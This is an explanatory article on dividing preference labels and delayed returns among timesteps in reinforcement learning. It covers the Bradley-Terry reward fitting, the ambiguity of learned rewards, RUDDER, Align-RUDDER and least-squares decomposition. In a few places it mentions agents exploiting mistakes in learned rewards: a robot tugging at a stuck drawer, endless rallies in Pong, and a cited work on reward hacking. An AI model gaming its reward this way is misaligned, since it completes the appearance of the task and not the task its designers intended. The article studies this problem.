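# Dividing a segment's preference label unevenly among its timesteps

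## What a comparison of two segments says about single timesteps

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave from human choices between pairs of short recordings of behaviour. A person watches both recordings and picks the better one. An algorithm turns many such choices into a numerical reward for every timestep, which is then used to train the system. The approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. However, each choice covers a whole recording, often about 50 timesteps long, and the person does not indicate which timesteps decided it. Credit redistribution divides one score for a whole stretch of behaviour among its timesteps. Several research groups have proposed ways to divide it unevenly, so that timesteps that seem to matter more receive more of the credit or blame.

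### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an environment one timestep at a time. At timestep $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent chooses an action $a_t$. For a robot, the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action might be the forces its motors apply. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

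In the standard setting, the environment also gives a reward, a number $r(s_t, a_t)$, at every timestep. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode (one run of the task) or a shorter stretch. Many algorithms multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

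A reward of the form $r(s, a)$ is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. If a robot earns 1 at every timestep when a drawer is open, that reward is Markovian as long as the state includes the drawer's position. A bonus for opening the drawer on the second attempt is Markovian only if the state also includes a count of attempts.

### Fitting a reward and training a policy in turn

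Earlier researchers had trained agents from human rankings on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The policy acts in the environment and trains on the current estimate of the reward. The system cuts pairs of segments, short runs of consecutive states and actions, from the resulting behaviour and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The segment label records which of the two the person preferred. A second network, the reward model, then trains to fit all labels collected so far, and the process repeats with the updated reward.

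The researchers measured success on tasks that already had a reward function, the true reward, which they hid from the agent. They could also use the true reward to replace the person with a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the segment with the higher true return. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human labels brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

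The loop matters because a changing policy reaches states that the early comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels the loop needs. Its agent first explores a wide range of states without any reward from the task, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. It then alternates between reward fitting and policy training, as before, but keeps its old experience. Because each update of the reward model changes the rewards of old steps, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels from a synthetic labeller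 matched an agent trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. The 2017 method, reimplemented with a newer training algorithm and given up to 2,100 labels, did worse than that newer algorithm trained on the true reward.

Lee and colleagues also showed why one might prefer a learned reward to a handwritten one. A simulated two-legged walker trained with the benchmark's own reward function reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it learned to use both legs when trained with a reward learned from 200 human comparisons.

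The method of fitting a reward model to comparisons of segments, then running reinforcement learning on it, is still widely used. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) calls it the "classic route" and classifies it as a method in which a single step gets credit only through the learned reward.

### From summed rewards to a probability

To fit a reward to comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the learned Markovian reward, and let the predicted return of a segment $A$ be the sum of the learned rewards along it:

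$$\hat R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

The model then gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as

$$P = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[\hat R(A) - \hat R(B)]\big)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

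Let $y$ be 1 if the person preferred $A$, 0 if the person preferred $B$, and ½ for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\,y \log P - (1-y)\log(1-P).$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choice the person actually made.

The idea that people compare segments by summed reward is a contested assumption. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected human labels in a grid-world delivery task and found that a segment's distance from optimal decision-making predicted the labels better than its summed reward. Summed reward is still the common choice, as *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) notes for learning from fixed datasets.

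### Every step of a segment receives the same push

Training changes each reward in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that reward changes. Two segments of 50 steps involve 100 separate rewards, but these enter the loss only through the difference $D = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for any one reward is the rate at which the loss changes with $D$, multiplied by the rate at which $D$ changes with that reward. The rate for the loss is

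$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = P - y.$$

The rate for $D$ is $+1$ for every step of $A$ and $-1$ for every step of $B$, because $D$ is a plain sum. Hence, for every timestep $t$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t^A} = P - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t^B} = y - P.$$

The right-hand sides do not contain $t$, so every step in a segment gets the same gradient. If the person chose $A$ and the model had given that choice a probability of 0.88, training pushes the reward of every step in $A$ up and the reward of every step in $B$ down, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 in both cases. A step where the robot grips the handle gets the same gradient as a step in the same segment where it moves through empty air. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same property, saying that a preference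 for a segment assigns equal credit to an early risky action and to the lucky state that followed it.

The result holds for any loss that depends on the segments only through their plain sums. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the size of the push but keeps it the same for every timestep. A discount factor inside the sum would make the pushes unequal by giving step $t$ a share proportional to $\gamma^t$, but that share would depend only on the step's position in the segment, not on what happened at that step. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out but called it a reasonable alternative.

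Learned rewards do differ from step to step, and the differences come mainly from recurrence. Imagine the reward as a table with one entry for each state-action pair $x$, and let $n_i^A(x)$ and $n_i^B(x)$ count how often $x$ occurs in the two segments of comparison $i$. The gradient for that entry is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(x)} = \sum_i (P_i - y_i)\,\big(n_i^A(x) - n_i^B(x)\big).$$

Suppose all entries in the table start at zero, so that every $P_i$ is 0.5. A pair that occurs once in each of eight preferred segments and two rejected ones gets a net upward push of $(8-2)\times 0.5 = 3$, while a pair that occurs once in each of five preferred and five rejected segments gets no net push. Over many comparisons, the table separates the two pairs by how often each occurs in preferred and rejected segments.

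By the same formula, if gripping and pulling occur equally often in every labelled segment, their entries receive the same gradient at every update, so further training on those labels cannot separate them. The data must contain a segment in which the robot grips but does not pull, or one that starts or ends between the two.

In practice, reward models are neural networks rather than tables, so the argument holds a little less exactly. Similar states share the network's parameters, so a label about one state also changes the rewards of states like it, and equal gradients on the outputs can change those outputs by different amounts. These differences come from the network's architecture and initial parameters, since the label contains no information about which step deserved more.

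### Many rewards fit the same labels

A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. In segment $A$, a robot arm approaches a drawer, grips the handle, pulls, and holds the drawer open. In segment $B$, the arm approaches from another side, misses the handle, retreats, and stops. All eight state-action pairs are different, and the person prefers $A$. Here are four rewards a model might learn.

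| Learned reward | Segment A: approach, grip, pull, hold open | Sum | Segment B: approach, miss, retreat, stop | Sum | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| On the outcome | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| On the cause | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Perverse | 3, 2, −4, 1 | 2 | −1, −1, 3, −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

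All four give the same loss, about 0.13. The example has eight unknown rewards, and the comparison depends on a single combination of them.

The four rewards would nevertheless train robots to behave very differently. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward model to score one state and action at a time, and the agent can combine steps in ways that no labelled segment did. Under the even reward, a robot that grips the closed drawer for the whole episode earns as much as one that opens it and holds it open. Under the perverse reward, the robot does best by hovering near the handle and never pulling. This would not happen if the learned sums were right for every segment the agent could produce, but the reward model is fitted only to the segments that people compared. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to this mismatch between training on segments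 and use on single steps.

The problem is worse when there are few labels. With 200 labelled pairs of 50-step segments, the data contain 20,000 timesteps but constrain only 200 differences between sums. Recurring states and the smoothness of the network narrow that gap but don't close it. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the choice among the rewards that fit then becomes arbitrary. They say the model gets the returns of the labelled segments right but the rewards within them wrong, and generalises badly to new behaviour. The learned rewards need not look as strange as those in the perverse row. For example, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report learned rewards that were almost flat within segments.

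Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited noisy comparisons of segments of every length, down to single transitions, would remove the ambiguity for everything that can happen in the environment. Human labellers, however, supply only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons.

Comparing two single steps would leave nothing to divide, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that shorter segments resolve the credit problems that come with comparing full trajectories. But people judge single moments poorly. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. The model learned more from each longer clip, though less per frame, and when clips were very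 short, the labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Lee and colleagues also got better results from longer segments than from single-step feedback, and they suggest that longer segments provide more context. Segments of a second or two are a compromise, and their labels still have to be divided among timesteps.

### The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary

One part of the ambiguity survives any number of comparisons between segments of equal length. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every state and action. A segment of $H$ steps gains $cH$, its rival gains $cH$ as well, and

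$$[\hat R(A) + cH] - [\hat R(B) + cH] = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B).$$

In the drawer example, adding 1 to the reward at every timestep changes the sums from 2 and 0 to 6 and 4, but the probability stays at 0.88. Training also never moves the overall level of the reward, because the $H$ upward and $H$ downward pushes in the gradients cancel. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero, noting that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined".

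If every episode has the same length, the constant does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But it can do great harm if the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Comparing equal-length segments by summed reward gives the same results in both versions.

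Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force episodes to a fixed length. (Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason: an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals information about the task.) The 2023 paper also describes a partial fix, letting segments continue past the end of an episode and setting the reward of those extra steps to zero. A segment with one such step then gains only $c(H-1)$ from the constant, so the constant no longer cancels. Even then, according to the paper, an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

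The zero point also affects credit redistribution. Suppose a four-step segment has a predicted return of 2, and a rule assigns 40% of that return to one important step. The step receives 0.8. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the return −2, so the step receives −0.8, even though the original and shifted rewards fit the labels equally well.

### Faster learning and a distorted reward

The person who gives the label may also not weigh every timestep equally. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological evidence that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. Some models, including the one in that paper, therefore drop the Markovian reward and let a timestep's reward depend on what came before it.

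Methods that keep a Markovian reward but divide the credit unevenly add a guess about which steps matter, which is information the labels lack. The guess may speed up learning, so that the agent reaches good behaviour with fewer labels or less practice. In the drawer example, the agent receives a reward for the pull sooner than a reward for the open drawer, and can more easily work out which action led to it. The guess may also distort the reward. If the true reward is for an open drawer but the reward model rewards pulling, a robot might collect reward by tugging at a drawer that is stuck.

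A more accurate learned reward does not necessarily train a better policy, and the 2017 experiments contain a hint of this. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggested that the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before high reward. If that is right, the reward model was less accurate about single steps but more useful for training. However, *VaDar* (2026) lists among the limitations of rewards learned from preferences that agents may exploit mistakes in them instead of completing the task. A test of credit redistribution therefore has to measure reward recovery, meaning how closely the learned reward matches the true one, separately from the performance of the policy it trains.

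## RUDDER: splitting a known return by changes in the predicted return

A preference label records only which of two segments is better, so a learning system has to estimate their scores before it can divide them among timesteps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses a simpler case in which the environment supplies the score as a number. The agent receives its whole return at the end of the episode and no reward before then. RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", trains a network to predict that return and rewards each timestep according to how much it changed the prediction.

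### Why a late reward slows learning

For example, an agent might have to pick up a key, carry it to a door and open the door to reach a treasure. It receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it reached the treasure and 0 otherwise. To improve, it has to learn that picking up the key was a good action, even though the reward may come many steps later.

Many algorithms approach this by estimating the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from choosing action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Delayed rewards hurt both of the standard ways to estimate it.

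Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for one step towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If all estimates start at zero and only the last step pays, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last step. The next episode can change the estimate one step earlier, and so on. Each move backwards also multiplies the first update by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a step ten places before the end has to wait at least ten more episodes for its first update, which is then less than two millionths of the reward. A common remedy, eligibility traces, passes news of a reward back over many steps at once, but the news shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about half a percent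 is left after 50 steps.

Monte Carlo learning skips the chain of estimates and averages the full returns observed after each state and action. The average is right in the long run, but each observed return includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that one random event late in an episode adds noise to the estimates of many earlier state-action pairs. The number of affected pairs grows exponentially with the length of the delay at first, then linearly once the event affects nearly every state the agent can reach.

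Both problems come from the expected future reward in the Q-value. If that future reward were zero after every step, the Q-value would equal the expected immediate reward, which the agent could learn by simple averaging. RUDDER aims to move reward to the steps that caused it, so that the expected future reward is as close to zero as possible.

### From predictions to rewards

The method first collects complete episodes and their returns. It then trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every timestep. The network reads an episode one timestep at a time and carries a memory forward. The training is ordinary supervised learning, because the return of each finished episode is known. Episodes whose returns the network predicts badly go into a buffer, and training samples them more often.

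Let $g_t$ be the network's prediction after it has read timesteps 1 to $t$, and let $g_0 = 0$. The redistributed reward for timestep $t$ is the change in the prediction:

$$R_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

In the key-and-door task, a successful episode might look like this:

| Timestep | Predicted return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pick up the key | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Carry the key to the door | 0.9 | 0 |
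| Open the door | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The four rewards add up to 1, the true return. Carrying the key earns no reward because the network's prediction already accounted for it once the agent had the key. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as here, the ideal redistributed reward is the change in the probability of success.

Now suppose the agent picks up the key, carries it to the door and then wanders off until time runs out. The predictions might be 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, which gives rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and −0.9. These add up to 0, again the true return. Picking up the key still earns 0.4, and wandering off is penalized by 0.9. Training on summed rewards and preference labels, by contrast, pushes down the reward of every step in a rejected segment equally.

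A real network makes errors, and the return may depend partly on chance that no network can foresee. An extra reward at the end of the episode therefore makes up the difference between the true return $G$ and the last prediction:

$$R_{\text{end}} = G - g_T.$$

If the final prediction in the table had been 0.95, this correction would have added the missing 0.05. In some experiments, the researchers spread the correction evenly over all timesteps instead.

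RUDDER predicts the return with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that can hold information over long stretches. An ordinary feedforward network would have to predict the return afresh from each state and action, so its errors would differ from step to step, and every jump in the error would become a false reward. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay constant until something relevant changes its memory, and subtracting one prediction from the next cancels any error they share.

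The agent can then train on the redistributed rewards with standard algorithms. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) groups RUDDER with methods that fit per-step rewards to the return by least squares or split the return evenly. The same subtraction can also be applied to the tokens (word pieces) of a language model's response.

### Theorem 1: the best policies stay the same

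Changing the reward usually risks changing which policies are best, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the delayed reward and the redistributed reward have the same best policies. They call two reward schemes return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return under both, and strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every episode.

The proof is short. With the correction included, the redistributed rewards in any episode add up to

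$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(g_t - g_{t-1}) + (G - g_T) = g_T + G - g_T = G.$$

Each episode's return is therefore unchanged. A policy affects only how likely each episode is, so each policy's expected return is also unchanged, and the same policies are optimal.

This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. Even random predictions would leave the best policies unchanged, because the correction would cancel their errors. The theorem does require that rewards are not discounted, since moving a discounted reward to an earlier step would make it count for more. It also requires the true return $G$, which preference labels do not supply, so whether the guarantee holds with them is a separate question.

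Potential shaping adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state. It is a special case of redistribution when the added rewards sum to zero over the episode. But it normally leaves the original reward in place, so the agent still has to trace a late reward back to its cause, whereas RUDDER replaces the late reward.

### Theorem 2: the ideal reward is a difference of Q-values

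Theorem 1 allows any redistribution, including useless ones, so the researchers also asked which one is best for learning. They call a redistribution optimal if, after every state and action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. Theorem 2 applies to tasks that pay only at the end and to redistributed rewards that depend on the current and previous state-action pairs. For a given policy $\pi$, such a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected reward at each step is

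$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid x_{t-1}, x_t] = \tilde Q^\pi(x_t) - \tilde Q^\pi(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ stands for the state-action pair at timestep $t$ and $\tilde Q^\pi$ is the Q-value under the original, delayed reward.

The agent that has just entered the room, with a Q-value of 0.5, shows why the expected future redistributed reward is zero. If it picks up the key half the time, raising the value to 0.9, and misses it half the time, lowering the value to 0.1, the next redistributed reward is +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, so its expectation is zero. The same holds at every step because, when the original reward arrives only at the end, the current Q-value is the average of the possible next Q-values.

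RUDDER proves in Theorem 3 that, under an optimal redistribution, the average immediate reward for an action equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state. Since that amount is the same for every action in the state, the agent can find the best action by comparing average immediate rewards, without looking ahead.

A perfect network would produce this reward, since its prediction at each step would be the Q-value. But Q-values depend on the policy. As the agent improves, picking up the key may raise the chance of success by a different amount than before, so the network's predictions have to change too. The researchers noted that it is difficult to prove that this joint process reaches an optimal policy. *Align-RUDDER*, a follow-up by Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022), cites a 2021 proof that the learning methods converge under commonly used assumptions.

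### Why the ideal reward is not Markovian

The formula in Theorem 2 contains two successive state-action pairs. A Markovian reward may depend only on the current one.

Suppose the key can be reached by a safe path that always gets there or a risky jump that sometimes fails. The Q-value is 0.5 on the path and 0.3 at the jump. Picking up the key raises the value to 0.9 in either case, so the same action in the same state earns 0.4 after the path and 0.6 after the jump, with the extra 0.2 being for having survived the jump.

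Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal reward cannot in general be Markovian. Such a reward would have to average to zero over the possible next state-action pairs, whatever the current pair. This gives one equation for each current pair, with the rewards of the possible next pairs as unknowns. If there are at least as many independent equations as unknowns, the only solution is a reward of zero everywhere, which cannot match a return that differs between policies. The researchers therefore work with a wider class of problems, in which state transitions are Markovian but rewards need not be.

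Averaging the reward over the ways of reaching the current state would make it Markovian again. In the example, picking up the key would then always earn the same amount, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. But the rewards in a single episode might no longer add up to its return, and the proof of Theorem 1 relies on their doing so. This trade-off matters for preference learning, which usually aims to learn a Markovian reward.

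### Explaining away

The network can also predict the return well and still assign credit badly. The delayed reward is Markovian only if the last state contains everything that determines the return. In the key-and-door task, the state might include a bit that is 1 whenever the agent holds the key. A network trained mainly on its final prediction can rely on that bit at the end instead of the moment when the agent picked up the key. Its prediction then stays flat for most of the episode and jumps at the last step, so the redistributed reward arrives as late as the original one. The researchers call this explaining away, because later states account for the return and the actions that caused it get no credit.

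To fix this, they give the network the differences between successive state-action pairs instead of the pairs themselves. The difference in the key bit is zero at every step except the one where the agent takes the key. To predict the return at the end, the network has to detect that step and store it in memory, and its prediction can change at that point.

The argument makes the strong assumption that the differences at separate steps are statistically independent, so that an earlier difference can't be inferred from a later one. Even here, if a door opens only with a key, its opening implies that the agent took the key earlier. Training on predictions at every timestep, not just the last, further encourages the network to use the information early. In the experiments on Atari video games, the researchers added loss terms for this purpose but still found explaining away in one game, *Double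 Dunk*.

### Why the method uses differences in predictions

Contribution analysis means measuring how much each input contributed to a network's output. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two established methods besides prediction differences. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline input, moves gradually to the real input, and adds up each input's effect on the output along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its value back through the network layer by layer to the inputs, keeping the total constant.

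Both methods divide a prediction among timesteps after the network has read the whole episode, so an early step's share depends on what happened later. Picking up the key in the same way might earn 0.4 in one episode and 0.1 in another because of later luck, and that variation is noise to the agent. The researchers found that with integrated gradients, this noise can exceed the noise in the original delayed reward. If relevance propagation starts from the actual return, it passes the noise back to earlier steps without reducing it.

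A prediction difference uses only what has happened so far, so luck that the network cannot foresee goes into the final correction and not into the rewards of earlier steps. The method can also assign each reward as the episode unfolds. It requires a network that can predict the final return at every timestep, and where that isn't possible, one of the other two methods is needed. The RUDDER paper used relevance propagation in one small task.

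RUDDER rules out plain gradients because they measure how the prediction would respond to a small change in an action. An action can be essential to the outcome even if changing it slightly would make no difference.

### Results on tasks with a known delay

The researchers built three main artificial tasks, each around a weakness of an existing approach. In all three, they counted how many episodes a method needed to perform close to optimally, across 100 trials.

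The first is a grid world with a bomb. The agent can defuse the bomb for a large but uncertain reward at the end, while each move towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each move away gives a small positive one. RUDDER learned faster than temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo learning and a tree-search method at every delay tested.

In the second task, The Choice, only the first action matters. It sends the agent into one of two branches, one of which gives a bonus. Random events afterwards raise or lower the final reward by large amounts that cancel on average. Monte Carlo learning has to average over this noise to find the bonus. RUDDER's network can learn how much each random event changes the reward and assign that amount to the step where the event happens, so the first step is credited with the bonus.

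The third task, Trace-Back, tests how quickly information travels backwards. In the basic version, the agent makes 20 moves, but only the first two affect the return. The right pair of moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The comparison included three kinds of potential shaping, each with three potential functions derived from RUDDER's redistribution.

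| Task and delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Best potential shaping | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice, 10 steps | 3,520 | 10,921 | not run | 66,141 |
| The Choice, 20 steps | 3,814 | 22,911 | not run | 171,572 |
| The Choice, 30 steps | 3,667 | 41,922 | not run | 305,894 |
| Trace-Back, 6 steps | 996 | not run | 4,036 | 14,720 |
| Trace-Back, 10 steps | 1,186 | not run | 10,982 | 44,017 |
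| Trace-Back, 20 steps | 1,049 | not run | 35,852 | 186,874 |

The average number of episodes in the table hardly changes with the delay for RUDDER but rises steeply for the other methods. At a delay of 50 steps in The Choice, RUDDER needed 3,884 episodes, against 73,243 for Monte Carlo learning. Individual trials varied a lot (the standard deviation for RUDDER at 10 steps was 2,344), but the gaps between methods are much larger than that.

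The researchers describe RUDDER as exponentially faster as delays grow. Exponential growth would multiply the number of episodes by a constant factor for every ten extra steps of delay, but the counts in the table don't grow that way. For Q-learning in The Choice, the factor was 2.6 between 10 and 20 steps, 1.8 between 20 and 30, and 1.5 between 30 and 40. RUDDER's advantage is large and widens with the delay, but more slowly over this range than the description suggests.

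The comparison also depends on which methods RUDDER is tested against. The researchers left Monte Carlo learning out of Trace-Back because it does not pass information backwards, which is what that task tests, but they acknowledge that it solves the task very fast. The counts also measure episodes of practice, not computing time, and training the LSTM takes extra computing time.

### Results on 52 Atari games

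The Atari games were a harder test because nobody had designed them to suit RUDDER. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training policies, and compared the combination with PPO alone. Both versions used the same exploration strategy and reward scaling, and the researchers tuned the settings for PPO without RUDDER. Each version trained on each game for 200 million frames, with three random seeds.

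Most Atari games award points during play, so the network learned to predict the accumulated score over stretches of about 500 steps. The agent mixed the learning signals from the original and redistributed rewards, giving more weight to the redistributed reward when the network's predictions were accurate. This weight fell to zero once the error in the final prediction reached a fifth of its maximum.

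RUDDER had a higher average score over the course of training in 32 games, and PPO alone did in 20. This measure favours fast learners. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher in 29 games and PPO alone in 23, so the benefit over the whole set was modest.

The improvement was much clearer in four games that the researchers selected because high scores depend on delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in *Bowling*, from 616 to 1,827 in *Solaris*, from 820 to 1,350 in *Venture* and from 1,616 to 4,770 in *Seaquest*. The redistributed rewards also made sense to a human viewer. In *Bowling*, where points arrive only after a full turn, the reward moved to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In *Seaquest*, the agent received a reward for surfacing to refill its oxygen.

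In other games, RUDDER lowered the final score, for example from 102,916 to 23,367 in *Gopher* and from 32,383 to 15,068 in *Hero*. The researchers traced most failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in *Breakout*, fitted only the first levels of *Qbert*, and produced false rewards in *Hero*.

They list this last problem among the method's limitations, warning that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". They add that the method may not help when rewards are not delayed and that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences.

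False rewards are consistent with Theorem 1, because the theorem concerns which policies are best, not how easily an agent finds them. Suppose the network wrongly assigns a reward of 0.3 to jumping. The final correction subtracts 0.3, so jumping brings no net gain over the episode. But the agent receives the reward immediately and the penalty only at the end, and it has to learn that the jump caused the penalty. An inaccurate redistribution thus creates a new delayed reward of the kind the method was meant to remove.

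### Align-RUDDER: a few demonstrations in place of the network

RUDDER can learn from successful episodes only if the agent finds some, and random exploration may take far too long to find one in a long task with many stages. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but usually only a few times, and an LSTM needs many examples. It also needs examples of failure, and Patil and colleagues argue that it generalises badly if it trains only on expert demonstrations and random failures, with no episodes of intermediate quality.

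Their version replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare proteins. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to share the regions that matter for their function, and aligning the sequences reveals those regions. Demonstrations of the same task should likewise share the steps that matter, such as taking the key and opening the door, even if the steps in between differ.

The procedure first groups similar changes of state into about 20 events at most, so that each demonstration becomes a short string of events. Matching an event with itself scores $1/p$, where $p$ is how often the event occurs in the demonstrations, so rare events such as taking a key count for more than common ones such as walking. A mismatch usually receives a small penalty. Using these scores, a standard alignment program lines up the demonstrations, and the result becomes a profile that records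 how well each event fits at each position.

The last step turns the profile into rewards. Let $S_t$ be the alignment score of the agent's first $t$ timesteps against the profile. The reward for timestep $t$ is

$$R_t = C\,(S_t - S_{t-1}),$$

where the constant $C$ scales the scores to the size of the demonstrations' returns. This is RUDDER's rule with an alignment score in place of the predicted return. A final correction again makes the rewards add up to the true return, so the best policies stay the same.

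Patil and colleagues tested how well the two models find the important steps in a small task where an agent has to collect a key and open a chest. They trained each model on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted an important step as found if it received more than the average reward in its sequence. Alignment found 96% of the important steps on average, and the LSTM found 46%. Unlike the game scores, this test directly measures where the models assign credit, but the task is very simple and the threshold is low.

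They also tried the method on mining a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, a task that requires a long series of tools and materials. The agent mined a diamond, "though not frequently".

Alignment assumes that the demonstrations follow the same underlying strategy, and the reward measures how closely the agent keeps to it. If the agent finds a better route that no demonstrator took, its steps may score poorly against the profile, and most of its reward will come from the correction at the end of the episode. The alignment score can also depend on everything the agent has done so far, so the redistributed reward is even further from Markovian than in the original method.

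## Least-squares decomposition and the uniform split

RUDDER's reward for a step depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. A simpler form of return decomposition learns a Markovian reward, with one value for each state-action pair, so that the rewards along each episode add up to the episode's return.

### Fitting step rewards to known returns

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that observes only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. They assume that every state-action pair has a fixed average reward, to which chance adds some noise. Let $G_i$ be the return of episode $i$, and let $n_i(x)$ count how often the pair $x$ occurs in it. The learned rewards minimise

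$$\sum_i \Big(G_i - \sum_x n_i(x)\,\hat r(x)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_x \hat r(x)^2.$$

The first term is ordinary linear regression, with the counts as inputs and the return as the output. The second term, weighted by a positive number $\lambda$, penalises large rewards and guarantees a single best solution. If the matrix $N$ holds the counts, with one row per episode, and the vector $G$ holds the returns, that solution is

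$$\hat r = (N^\top N + \lambda I)^{-1} N^\top G,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The second term also determines how a return is divided when several divisions fit the data equally well. Suppose the only episode so far contains four different pairs and had a return of 4. Any four rewards that sum to 4 fit it perfectly, but the penalty is smallest when they are equal. Each pair therefore gets $4/(4+\lambda)$, which is just under 1 for a small $\lambda$.

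Further episodes can separate the pairs if some pairs occur without the others. Efroni and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the learned rewards that is tighter for mixtures of steps that the data cover well. One of their algorithms favours policies that produce poorly covered mixtures, and so collects the missing data. The agent's total shortfall against the best policy then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. These guarantees apply to environments with a finite number of states and actions.

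They also require the return to be a sum of Markovian rewards. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives examples where this is reasonable, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies the same idea to a weekly reward, fitting predictions for the week's 12 decisions so that their sum matches that reward.

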